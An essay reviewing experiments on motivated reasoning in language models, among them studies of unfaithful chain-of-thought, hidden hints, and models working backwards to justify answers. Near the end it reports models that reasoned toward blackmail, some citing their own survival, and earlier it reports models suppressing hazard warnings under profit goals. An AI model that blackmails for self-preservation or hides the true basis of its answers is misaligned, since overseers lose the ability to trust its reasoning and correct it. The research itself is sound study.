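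The result is also hard to explain with the motivated-reasoning account. If models reason towards whatever conclusion serves their objective, a safety objective should have made them more cautious. Either they were already so cautious that they could hardly become more so, in which case we can learn little from the comparison, or they could have become more cautious and the objective didn't work as a directional goal.

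So's replication in five other industries would be a better test of this, because a safety objective would have had plenty of room to lower the rate of permissive answers. That rate was 53.8 per cent without an objective and 65.8 per cent with the profit objective. The increase ranged from 5.8 percentage points in healthcare to 20.0 in advice on mergers.

"Reasonable diligence" is the most puzzling entry in the table because a person asked to be diligent has no stake in good news, yet this wording had nearly as large an effect as "sound business judgement". The result might be due to chance, since each objective had only 360 trials. Or all these phrases might suggest a busy executive who doesn't want to hear about small problems, which would support the idea that models infer an instruction.

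One preliminary result points the other way. In So's experiment, the effect of the profit objective fell from about 20 points to 3 when o4-mini was set to reason at greater length. If the model had correctly understood that the company wanted fewer warnings, more reasoning shouldn't have made it less compliant. But it might have worked out that ignoring a hazard is bad for profits. There were only 10 trials for each combination, so I don't put much weight on this result.

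### Stakes without an order

A stake can shift a model's verdicts even when no one gives the model an objective. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated judges learned what their verdicts would lead to, such as retraining or decommissioning. In 58 of 72 comparisons, their verdicts became more lenient or stayed the same. But someone who learns that a guilty verdict carries a heavy penalty may reasonably demand stronger evidence, so this could again be a change of cut-off.

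A numerical estimate with a known correct value avoids some of the problems with words like "severe". In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) asked nine models to help an auditor estimate items such as unpaid debts. Management's figure was always $1.1 million below what the audit team expected. Management gave two reasons, each accounting for half the difference, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported an estimate exactly halfway between the two figures. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reached that estimate in 371 of 432 trials.

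Somebody then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. When the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower figure, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. In other trials, the officer added that the client would soon be hiring and that the auditor would have a good chance if the audit went well. The models then referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the added remark was about an office move.

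When the engagement partner, who supervises the audit, asked for a higher and more cautious figure, the six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent when the prompt only asked them to confirm or revise. A partner's opinion, unlike a client's wish, is a legitimate part of an audit. Wang observes that models behaved alike where professional rules were explicit and differed where the rules left room for judgement.

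These models are much newer than most of those in the profit experiment, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. The pressure in the audit came after the models had read the evidence and committed to a figure. Tetlock found that telling people they would be accountable made little difference at that stage, and Little and Nunnari's participants were less affected by which side they were on when they learned it late. A goal that a model has from the start might still affect its first estimate.

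### Summaries for the defence

Some prompts go beyond naming an objective and assign the model a side. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases. Each model summarised each decision four times, which gave 1,600 summaries. For criminal cases, the model wrote once as a judge, once as a prosecutor, once as a defence attorney and once with no role.

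Other models then extracted the facts and the legal reasoning from each decision, labelled each item as good, bad or neutral for the defence, and checked which items appeared in each summary. The slant score was the percentage of favourable items that a summary kept minus the percentage of unfavourable items it kept. If a role made the model select facts that helped its side, the defence summaries should have had the highest score.

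| Summary of a criminal case | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 to 4.8 | −6.1 to −4.4 |
| Judge | 2.6 to 3.0 | −9.7 to −7.1 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 to 1.9 | −10.5 to −9.3 |
| Defence attorney | 1.2 to 4.1 | −3.6 to −2.5 |
| Expert's summary from a law blog | 1.2 to 4.1 | −6.2 to −3.7 |

*Slant towards the defence in percentage points, as measured by two evaluator models, from Cho and colleagues.*

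The defence summaries favoured the defence more than the prosecutor's summaries on both measures. But the summaries written with no role selected facts more favourable to the defence than the defence summaries did. These differences are small compared with how much the scores varied between ways of running the evaluation. For legal reasoning, the order is closer to what one would expect, with the defence attorney the least unfavourable to the defendant.

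Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and noticed a much stronger slant. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries, favourable to the defence. The defence summaries by o1 were about twice as long as those with no role (670 words against 337), yet defence summaries generally included fewer facts. The extra space presumably went to argument, which could make a summary seem partisan even if its selection of facts was fairly balanced.

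The results that Cho and colleagues interpret as motivated reasoning may have a simpler explanation in the prompts. The researchers told the model playing the defence attorney to summarise the arguments that would help the client, then the facts that supported those arguments, and then to answer likely objections. They told the model playing the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. A model that did exactly what it was told would produce one-sided defence summaries and more balanced prosecution summaries.

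### Does an instructed advocate believe its case?

Models can argue well for a side they wouldn't otherwise take. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a judge model rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the debating model's prior view. As with a barrister, we can learn little from the quality of a model's argument about whether the model has a directional goal.

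A model may drop an advocate's role when the evidence goes against it, but its instructions can also be a reason. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read political statements charitably and gave it a fact-check of each. The model kept to the charitable role in all 44 runs where it rated the statement as at least largely plausible, and in none of the 71 where it rated the statement as distorted. However, the prompt said that fact-checks took priority over the role, so the model was partly following instructions when it abandoned the role. The model also produced the plausibility ratings itself, so a critical reading could have caused a low rating rather than resulted from it.

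I think the best explanation for the legal summaries is that the models accurately performed a one-sided task. Little and Nunnari's participants also argued for an assigned side, but they changed how they planned to vote, which the assignment hadn't asked them to do. Nobody asked the models in the legal study for their own view of the case after they had written for the defence. Without evidence of a similar change in their views, we don't need to assume that the assignment gave them a directional goal. Replications of political-psychology experiments don't provide that evidence either, since *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without an assigned persona did not reproduce the human pattern.

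The profit experiment comes closer, because "maximise profitability" isn't a request for lower severity ratings or fewer reports to the board. But the objective doesn't clearly favour a conclusion. Serious accidents are expensive, and without the objective most of the models' chains of thought used money as a reason for caution. A model working out what would be most profitable could be pursuing an accuracy goal about that question and still get the answer wrong. The objective would count as a directional goal only if it made the model favour the conclusion that the factory is safe, and changed its estimate of the danger even when the prompt is only about the chance that someone will be hurt.

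## Does asking a model to be accurate work as it does in people?

People usually think harder about an answer when they are told they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know, provided they are told before they see the evidence. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Neeley Pate and colleagues put the same instruction in prompts to ten models. They used four studies of American political opinion from 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 participants in total.

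| Topics | Directional goal | Accuracy goal | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An energy law | Participants expect to justify their party affiliation | Participants expect to justify their opinion | The directional goal moved people towards their party; the accuracy goal changed little |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | A text casts political doubt on the science | Warnings, corrections and a request to be accurate | Doubt lowered support; the remedies raised it again |
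| Oil drilling and an immigration bill | The parties are far apart | The parties are not far apart | People followed their party only when the parties were far apart |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | The parties are far apart, or the policy affects the participant | Neither | Endorsements, polarisation and personal stakes all played a part |

*The four studies that Pate and colleagues repeated.*

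Each model read the same texts as the participants and rated its support for the policy on the same numerical scale. Pate and colleagues requested 3,574 answers from each model, with at least 44 in each of the 73 conditions.

They then checked whether the conditions that raised support in people also raised it in models. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how often the model and the people agree, across every pair of conditions, on which one produced more support. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.24 over the four studies, meaning it agreed with people on about 62 per cent of pairs (ignoring ties), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other two models with results for every study averaged 0.17 and 0.22. Only 3 of 22 correlations were both positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

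Eighteen of the expected 40 correlations are missing because the models often declined to give an opinion, in some cases explaining that an AI has none. Pate and colleagues excluded a model from a study if it skipped more than a tenth of the answers in any condition, which left Claude Haiku 4.5 with no results. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt set a directional goal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined mainly when it set no goal.

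Pate and colleagues also asked the five models without built-in reasoning to explain themselves before answering. These models then declined less often, and their support for a policy was usually more consistent with their own ratings of the arguments for and against it. But their answers came no closer to people's.

These correlations are weak evidence about accuracy goals, because the conditions also differed in which party had endorsed a policy and how strong the arguments were. In the energy study, the accuracy goal barely changed people's opinions, so a model that ignored it would have matched them. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, the models supported the technology in almost every condition, which left few differences to compare. Most of the ten models were also small, and larger ones might react differently.

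Some of the directional goals relied on a party loyalty that the main prompts didn't supply. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic participants where they could, because many models lean left, but they didn't tell the models to be Democrats. If a Swiss tourist had to justify her loyalty to the Democrats, she probably wouldn't become more loyal to them, but that wouldn't show that she has no wishes. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, Pate and colleagues gave some models a party, an age, an income and other characteristics, and the results still didn't resemble people's. But that study created its directional goal by casting doubt on the science, not by reminding people of their party.

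Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona may not emulate human motivated reasoning, which matters to anyone hoping to replace survey participants with models. The models could still have goals. If reward training had already given a model something like an accuracy goal, an instruction to be accurate might add nothing. A model that tends to stay out of politics might decline to answer, which counts as missing data in this study. A close match with people wouldn't have proved much either, since the models may have learned the human results from published papers.

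### Tips and threats

Questions with known answers make a better test of an accuracy goal than political opinions do. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, adding sentences that should make a right answer matter more. In some prompts they offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. In others they threatened to shut the model down, or to kick a puppy, if it answered wrongly.

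Neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference overall. The shutdown threat was written as an email, and some Gemini models did worse with it because they replied to the email instead of answering the question. Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 percentage points with some prompts and fell by up to 35 with others. But each model answered each question only 25 times per prompt, and with thousands of comparisons, chance alone could produce differences this large.

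According to Kunda, wanting to be right helps people only if they have a better strategy and can use it at will. If a model already uses its best method, offering it a tip won't help. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit another, that the offer creates nothing like a goal, perhaps because a model can't spend the money.

### Reasoning length as effort

In people, an accuracy goal works largely by making them think more. The closest counterpart in a model is probably a longer chain of thought, which reward training can produce without anyone asking for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Fixed rules determined whether each answer was correct, and the reward was a score for correctness plus a score for using the right format. Neither score depended on length, but the model's answers grew longer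 as training went on.

This reward resembles an accuracy goal, though it would favour a wrong answer if the rules marked it as correct. Training a model with it is more like spending years teaching someone to be careful than telling them today that somebody will check their work.

Chains of thought do seem to get longer as problems get harder, at least on some tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier finding by de Varda and others that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of task and was 0.97 between types. Hu and Wang found a similar match in two open models from OpenAI. Having to carry reliably slows people down on sums written in digits but not on sums written in words, and the larger model's reasoning lengths showed the same pattern. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found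 no general correspondence between reasoning length and people's response times on tasks with invented words.

Hu and Wang also varied both models' reasoning effort directly, using a setting with low, medium and high levels. This barely affected how much the models wrote about arithmetic and had modest effects elsewhere. Hu and Wang think the setting works as an upper limit, and that the models learned in training how much to reason about each problem. The setting matters more in some newer models. Wei et al. (2026), in *Exstill*, report that raising it from 25 to 100 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increased the model's output about 2.5 times and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent.

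Longer reasoning isn't always better, however. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, had open models answer hard mathematics and science questions 25 times each, and found that longer answers tended to be less accurate (average correlation −0.59). They proposed measuring effort by how late the model's predictions settle. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction after each one. Some predictions settle early, while others keep changing until the last few layers. Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate (0.69). Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into only five groups before calculating these correlations, which tends to make them large. One measure of the model's confidence did almost as well (0.61).

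Long answers may also be less accurate for reasons other than their length. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites a suggestion that a model writes a short answer when it starts on the right path, and a long one when it starts badly and has trouble recovering. To find out whether extra reasoning causes mistakes, an experimenter has to control how much the model reasons.

### Irrelevant facts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models while requesting different amounts of reasoning. In one task, models had to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also contained up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, but the answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. The chains of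 thought that Gema and colleagues read often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable, and it improved with more reasoning when the irrelevant material was computer code.

Another of their tasks closely resembles Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment, in which accountable students let worthless facts weaken their predictions of Robert's grades. Gema and colleagues gave models facts about students, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress, and asked for each student's grade. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the model relied mainly on study hours however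 long it reasoned.

Gema and colleagues also noticed models trying to use all the information in the prompt, much as Tetlock and Boettger's students had. But sleep and stress, unlike Robert's tennis, sound relevant to grades. Also, no version of the grade task gave the models only the study hours.

With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse at predicting grades, but Qwen3-32B got better and several others showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where reasoning makes models less accurate. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to the problems, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

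In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in more varied material. They added irrelevant documents, unrelated chats or text that misleadingly resembled the question to eleven existing tests. The misleading text cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. The more the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer additions didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the resemblance was apparently what made the models reason longer. But the resemblance could have caused both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than Gema's that the reasoning itself reduces accuracy.

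Lee and colleagues then tested several remedies. One was a prompt meant to help models find what they need in a large body of text. They also trained models with rewards, first only for right answers, and then also for picking out the useful information.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Reward for right answers | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for right answers and for picking out useful information | 33.4 | 44.4 |

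*Average scores with misleadingly similar text in the prompt, from Lee and colleagues.*

The prompt hardly helped, and with unrelated chats it made both models slightly worse. The reward for right answers helped the smaller model much more than the larger one, which improved very little. Adding the reward for picking out useful information raised both models' scores by about two more points. Rewarding only right answers also reinforces answers that a model reached without using the relevant text. People also often benefit more from a procedure than from being told to be objective.

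### An instruction before or after the evidence

Tetlock's late warnings of accountability had no effect, and the same experiment can be more exact with a language model. When a model that reads from left to right processes the token *x*ᵢ, its internal state at that position depends only on the text up to that point:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

An instruction to be accurate or loyal can change all of the model's states that encode the evidence if it comes before the evidence, but none of them if it comes after.

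An accuracy instruction that comes after the evidence can still affect the answer, because later tokens can attend to both. If the instruction works by changing how the model encodes the evidence, it should have a much larger effect when it comes before the evidence. Its position should matter little if it instead changes how later tokens use the evidence. Letting the model reason before it answers should narrow any gap between early and late instructions, because each token of the chain of thought can attend to both the evidence and the instruction. Repeating the evidence after a late instruction should narrow the gap further, because the model encodes the second copy with the instruction already in context.

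*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that an early question changes how a model encodes what follows. The researchers examined the internal states of Llama 70B as it picked an item from a list, such as the only fruit. When the question came after the list, the model worked out what to look for and then found the stored item that matched. When the question came first, the model mostly marked each item as a match or not while reading it. To check this, the researchers replaced the internal states of the items with states from other runs, so that only a wrong item carried the mark. The model then tended to choose that item, whereas the same replacement had little effect when the question came last.

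They used only examples that the model normally answered correctly, so a change in the process need not change the answer. In other tasks, changing the process does change the answer. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 small models reading-comprehension questions with four options. The models got 69 per cent right when the passage came before the question and options, and 55 per cent when it came after them, which was hardly better than with no passage. Models that read in both directions showed almost no difference. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8 of the nearly 15 points, and asking the models to reason step by step roughly halved the gap.

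These two remedies worked as the argument about rereading predicts. Ok and Lee attribute the main result to the models having encoded the options before they knew what the passage contained. The result may still seem surprising, because a model that sees the question first can read the passage with the question in mind. But moving part of a prompt changes both what can influence that part and what it can influence. Position should matter less for an accuracy instruction, because "be accurate" means much the same whatever the evidence is.

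Moving an instruction also changes how far it is from the answer, and earlier experiments on where to put it have had conflicting results. *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) reports better results with the instruction last, and *Sample Design Engineering* (2024) with the instruction first. In *BAMBOO* (2023), the best position depended on the model and the task. *MGAL* (2026) offers one possible reason. Moving an instruction within a long document improved answers about nearby parts and worsened answers about distant ones.

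None of these experiments varied whether an instruction to be accurate came before or after the evidence. A fair test would put that instruction before the evidence and a neutral sentence of the same length after it, then swap the two. It could use a task with a known error, such as predicting grades from study hours and irrelevant facts, and ask for answers with and without a chain of thought. The wording may matter too. Unlike "find the fruit", "be accurate" doesn't specify what a model should mark in each item as it reads. An instruction to ignore facts that have no bearing on grades would specify this, so it might benefit more from coming first.

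## Does a model need a plausible justification to reach its conclusion?

A language model can write a justification for almost any conclusion, so the presence of one is weak evidence that the model needed it. Kunda's justification constraint would hold for a model only if the justification helped produce the answer and the model gave up a favoured answer when it had no good justification for it.

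### Three ways to reach the same wrong answer

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune has the shortest day. The model correctly answers Jupiter. The experimenter then adds a hint to the prompt, "An expert thinks the answer is Saturn." Now the model writes that Saturn is the most flattened planet, that fast rotation flattens a planet, and that Saturn must therefore have the shortest day. Both facts are true but the conclusion is false, and the model doesn't mention the expert.

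Three processes could have produced this text. The hint may have determined the answer before the model wrote anything, in which case the remarks about flattening are a rationalisation. Or, in Kunda's pattern, the hint may have given the model something like a goal of reaching Saturn, so that it mentioned the flattening but not the lengths of the days, and Saturn then followed from what it had written. Or the model may have been unsure about the two largest planets, treated the expert's opinion as evidence, and not mentioned that opinion in its explanation.

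Experimenters can try to tell these apart by changing the reasoning and having the model answer again, with the hint still in the prompt.

| Change to the reasoning | Rationalisation | Kunda's pattern | Hint used as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Saturn | Usually Jupiter | Saturn |
| Cut it off partway | Saturn | Saturn more often the later the cut | Saturn |
| Replace the flattening with the lengths of the two days | Saturn | Jupiter | Jupiter, if the model trusts the figures more than the expert |

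*The answer to expect under each explanation.*

To tell whether a model is rationalising or using a hint as evidence, the experimenter has to change how reliable the hint is, for example by saying that somebody picked the hinted answer at random. A model that was using the hint as evidence should then go back to Jupiter. Removing the reasoning doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a model that trusts the expert may also settle on Saturn before it starts to write.

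The table is also based on the assumption that the reasoning happens in the text. A network does a lot of computation before it writes a word. If it searches its knowledge one-sidedly at that stage, deleting the text won't undo the search.

### From planted hints to working backwards

The hint experiments go back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Some hints were indirect, such as a series of example questions whose answers were all the same letter.

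In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced a test in which they stopped a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, they took the rest of the reasoning to be a rationalisation.

Models seem to rationalise even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested 15 leading models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes leaned towards "yes" or "no" for a particular type of question, and wrote arguments to support contradictory answers. The models might have recalled different facts each time, but Arcuschin and colleagues thought several lines of evidence favoured rationalisation. Still, a leaning towards "yes" isn't much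 like a wish, because it favours whichever thing the question names first.

The clearest case comes from 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out as 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4. The tracing showed that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, cite this as a case of a model taking its answer from the prompt and not from its reasoning.

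The model wrote a step that would justify the answer, but it chose the step for that purpose. If a model can invent whatever fact it needs, having to give a justification hardly limits what it can conclude. We don't know how common this is, because such tracing takes so much labour that researchers have applied it only to individual examples (Jia and Mu, 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*).

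### Detecting a switch from inside the model

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalisation in thousands of cases. They gave three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), AQuA (algebra word problems) and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered each question first without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag labelling one option as correct, or an earlier answer that the prompt presented as the model's own.

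An answer counted as *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *resistant* if it kept its original answer against the hint, and *aligned* if it chose the hinted option both with and without the hint. Suppose the model answers Jupiter without a hint. If the hint is Saturn, then answering Saturn is motivated and answering Jupiter is resistant. If the hint is Jupiter, answering Jupiter is aligned.

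So "motivated" here means only that the answer switched, and any of the three processes above could cause that. The models rarely switched to an option that no hint had pointed to, so most of the switches weren't accidents. But an expert's opinion and a "correct choice" tag are both real evidence, and a model with no preference should sometimes follow them. The earlier-answer hint produced the most switches, but its prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which is close to asking it to defend that answer.

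Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on the models' internal activity. For the expert and tag hints, they used only responses whose reasoning didn't contain words such as "hint" or "expert". Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could partly predict whether the model would switch. Given one case in which the model would switch and one in which it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure varied with the model, benchmark and type of hint.

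They also compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the whole response and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and a probe applied at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama.

A probe could make such predictions from how sure the model is of its own answer and how credible the hint seems, even if the model had not decided before it started to reason. If you know that a student is unsure of her answer and trusts her teacher, you can predict before she has thought about it that she will go along with the teacher. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switch.

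Mirtaheri and Belkin used another set of probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, a probe's accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

This U-shaped curve doesn't rule out Kunda's pattern, in which a goal should affect the reasoning throughout, because a goal could affect the middle steps even if a probe can't read the hinted letter there. While the model is writing about flattened planets, its internal state may have more to do with Saturn's shape than with option B. The rise at the end doesn't show that the hint determined the answer, since probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had rejected it.

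### How much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried to measure this. They had models answer each question with and without a hint, and then swapped the reasoning between the two prompts. Let *P*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular prompt and a particular piece of reasoning. Then

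direct effect = *P*(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − *P*(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *P*(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − *P*(original prompt, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of answering Saturn with its original prompt and reasoning. If adding the hint alone raises this to 15 per cent, and swapping in the remarks about flattening alone raises it to 70, the direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect is 60.

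Zaman and Srivastava used only cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it affected the answer both directly and through the reasoning, and which effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was usually larger when a tag gave the answer away. The effect through the reasoning was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in earlier examples. With the tag, Qwen3 32B differed from the other models because its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

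The reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. But this indirect effect doesn't rule out rationalisation, because it shows only that the text can persuade a model that hasn't seen the hint. People can also persuade others with arguments they made up after deciding.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced the effect sentence by sentence. They took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion swayed a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, and picked one response to each question that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first sentence of each response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of suggested answers usually rose gradually as they added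 sentences, and seldom jumped at any single sentence.

The researchers call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint seems to influence many small choices about which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Kunda's pattern. Ditto's participants likewise did less checking when the news was good.

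However, Macar and colleagues chose only responses that ended in the suggested answer, so support for that answer had to grow as they copied more of the text. A useful comparison would be reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The drop in "Wait" is also ambiguous, because a model that treats the professor's opinion as good evidence has less reason to check its own work.

### What an unmentioned hint tells us

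A model that uses a hint as evidence may not need to write it down. The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains that writing out an intermediate result helps a model when it couldn't otherwise work out that result, because the model can refer back to it later. A hint doesn't have to be worked out, and it is already in the prompt.

Many reasoning models also produce two texts, a private chain of thought and a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the result. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. But the count relied on keywords, and a text can mention a hint without stating that it affected the result.

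Whether a model mentions a hint also depends partly on chance. Zaman and Srivastava had models answer the same question, with the same hint, many times. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. They take this as a sign that many explanations are incomplete rather than false. That may be right, but a model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses would produce about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89.

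### Does the text cause the answer?

Cox and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They used five small models without special training in reasoning and four types of yes-or-no question. For questions a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with three dots. This changed no more than 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type.

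When they instead replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, the answers changed more often. One task asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Removing the reasoning changed 6 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, while misleading reasoning changed 78 per cent. So misleading reasoning can change an answer even when the model doesn't need reasoning to reach it. This also makes the direct effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured harder to interpret, because the original reasoning supports the original answer and may override an answer that the hint had already determined.

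Removing text can change a model's answer just because it leaves an unusual format. In *Why2Speak* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning with neutral filler changed 40 per cent of its decisions about whether to act, while keeping the first half and cutting the rest changed 28 per cent. Much of the change therefore seems to come from disrupting the usual format. This makes the low figures from Cox and colleagues more convincing, since disruption would have raised them.

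Jia and Mu inserted an error into one step of a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

*Percentages for Gemma 2 9B, from Jia and Mu.*

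The model was more likely to follow the error when the questions were harder for it. The benchmarks didn't all use the same kinds of error, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu compared the same kind of error across benchmarks. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time in school mathematics and 64.5 per cent of the time in harder multistep arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason, followed the errors less often.

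Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning has little effect on a model's answers to easy questions. But a model may also answer correctly because it corrected an error in the reasoning. Jia and Mu used a second model to judge whether each error had been corrected or ignored. Among the answers that stayed correct, the share in which the error was judged to be ignored ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on how they worded the second model's instructions.

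Macar and colleagues added sentences to reasoning in which models were considering blackmail. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point changed the outcome much more than sentences written by people or other models, which barely changed it. Experiments with artificial errors may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own reasoning.

They also found that some stated reasons had almost no effect on what models chose. Some models wrote that their own survival came first and then chose blackmail, but removing such statements hardly changed how often they chose it. The steps in which they planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

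Larger models also seem to depend on their reasoning mainly when questions are hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track the likely answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned. On easy MMLU questions, the probes often revealed the final answer long before the text did. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work towards the answer as they wrote. Stopping the models as soon as a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent on MMLU but only 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

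Deciding whether to refuse a dangerous request seems to be like answering an easy question in this respect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that even a very short piece of the reasoning usually determined whether the model would refuse, and the rest seldom changed the decision.

### Pushing a model towards an answer

Researchers can also change a model's inclination directly and see whether it produces reasons to match. One method, called steering, adds a pattern to the network's internal activity that makes one answer more likely. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. In one example, a user asked Qwen3 4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using the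 tool, it reasoned that the user wanted the song, so setting the volume was the right action, and it set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues found that steering worked better when the model was allowed to reason. On one benchmark, steering it towards using a tool changed 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. Steering it away from tools changed 49 per cent with reasoning and 18 per cent without. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, turning it off should have made little difference. The results fit Kunda's account, in which reasoning gives a person more opportunity to build a case. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so longer responses also received more steering, which could explain some of the difference.

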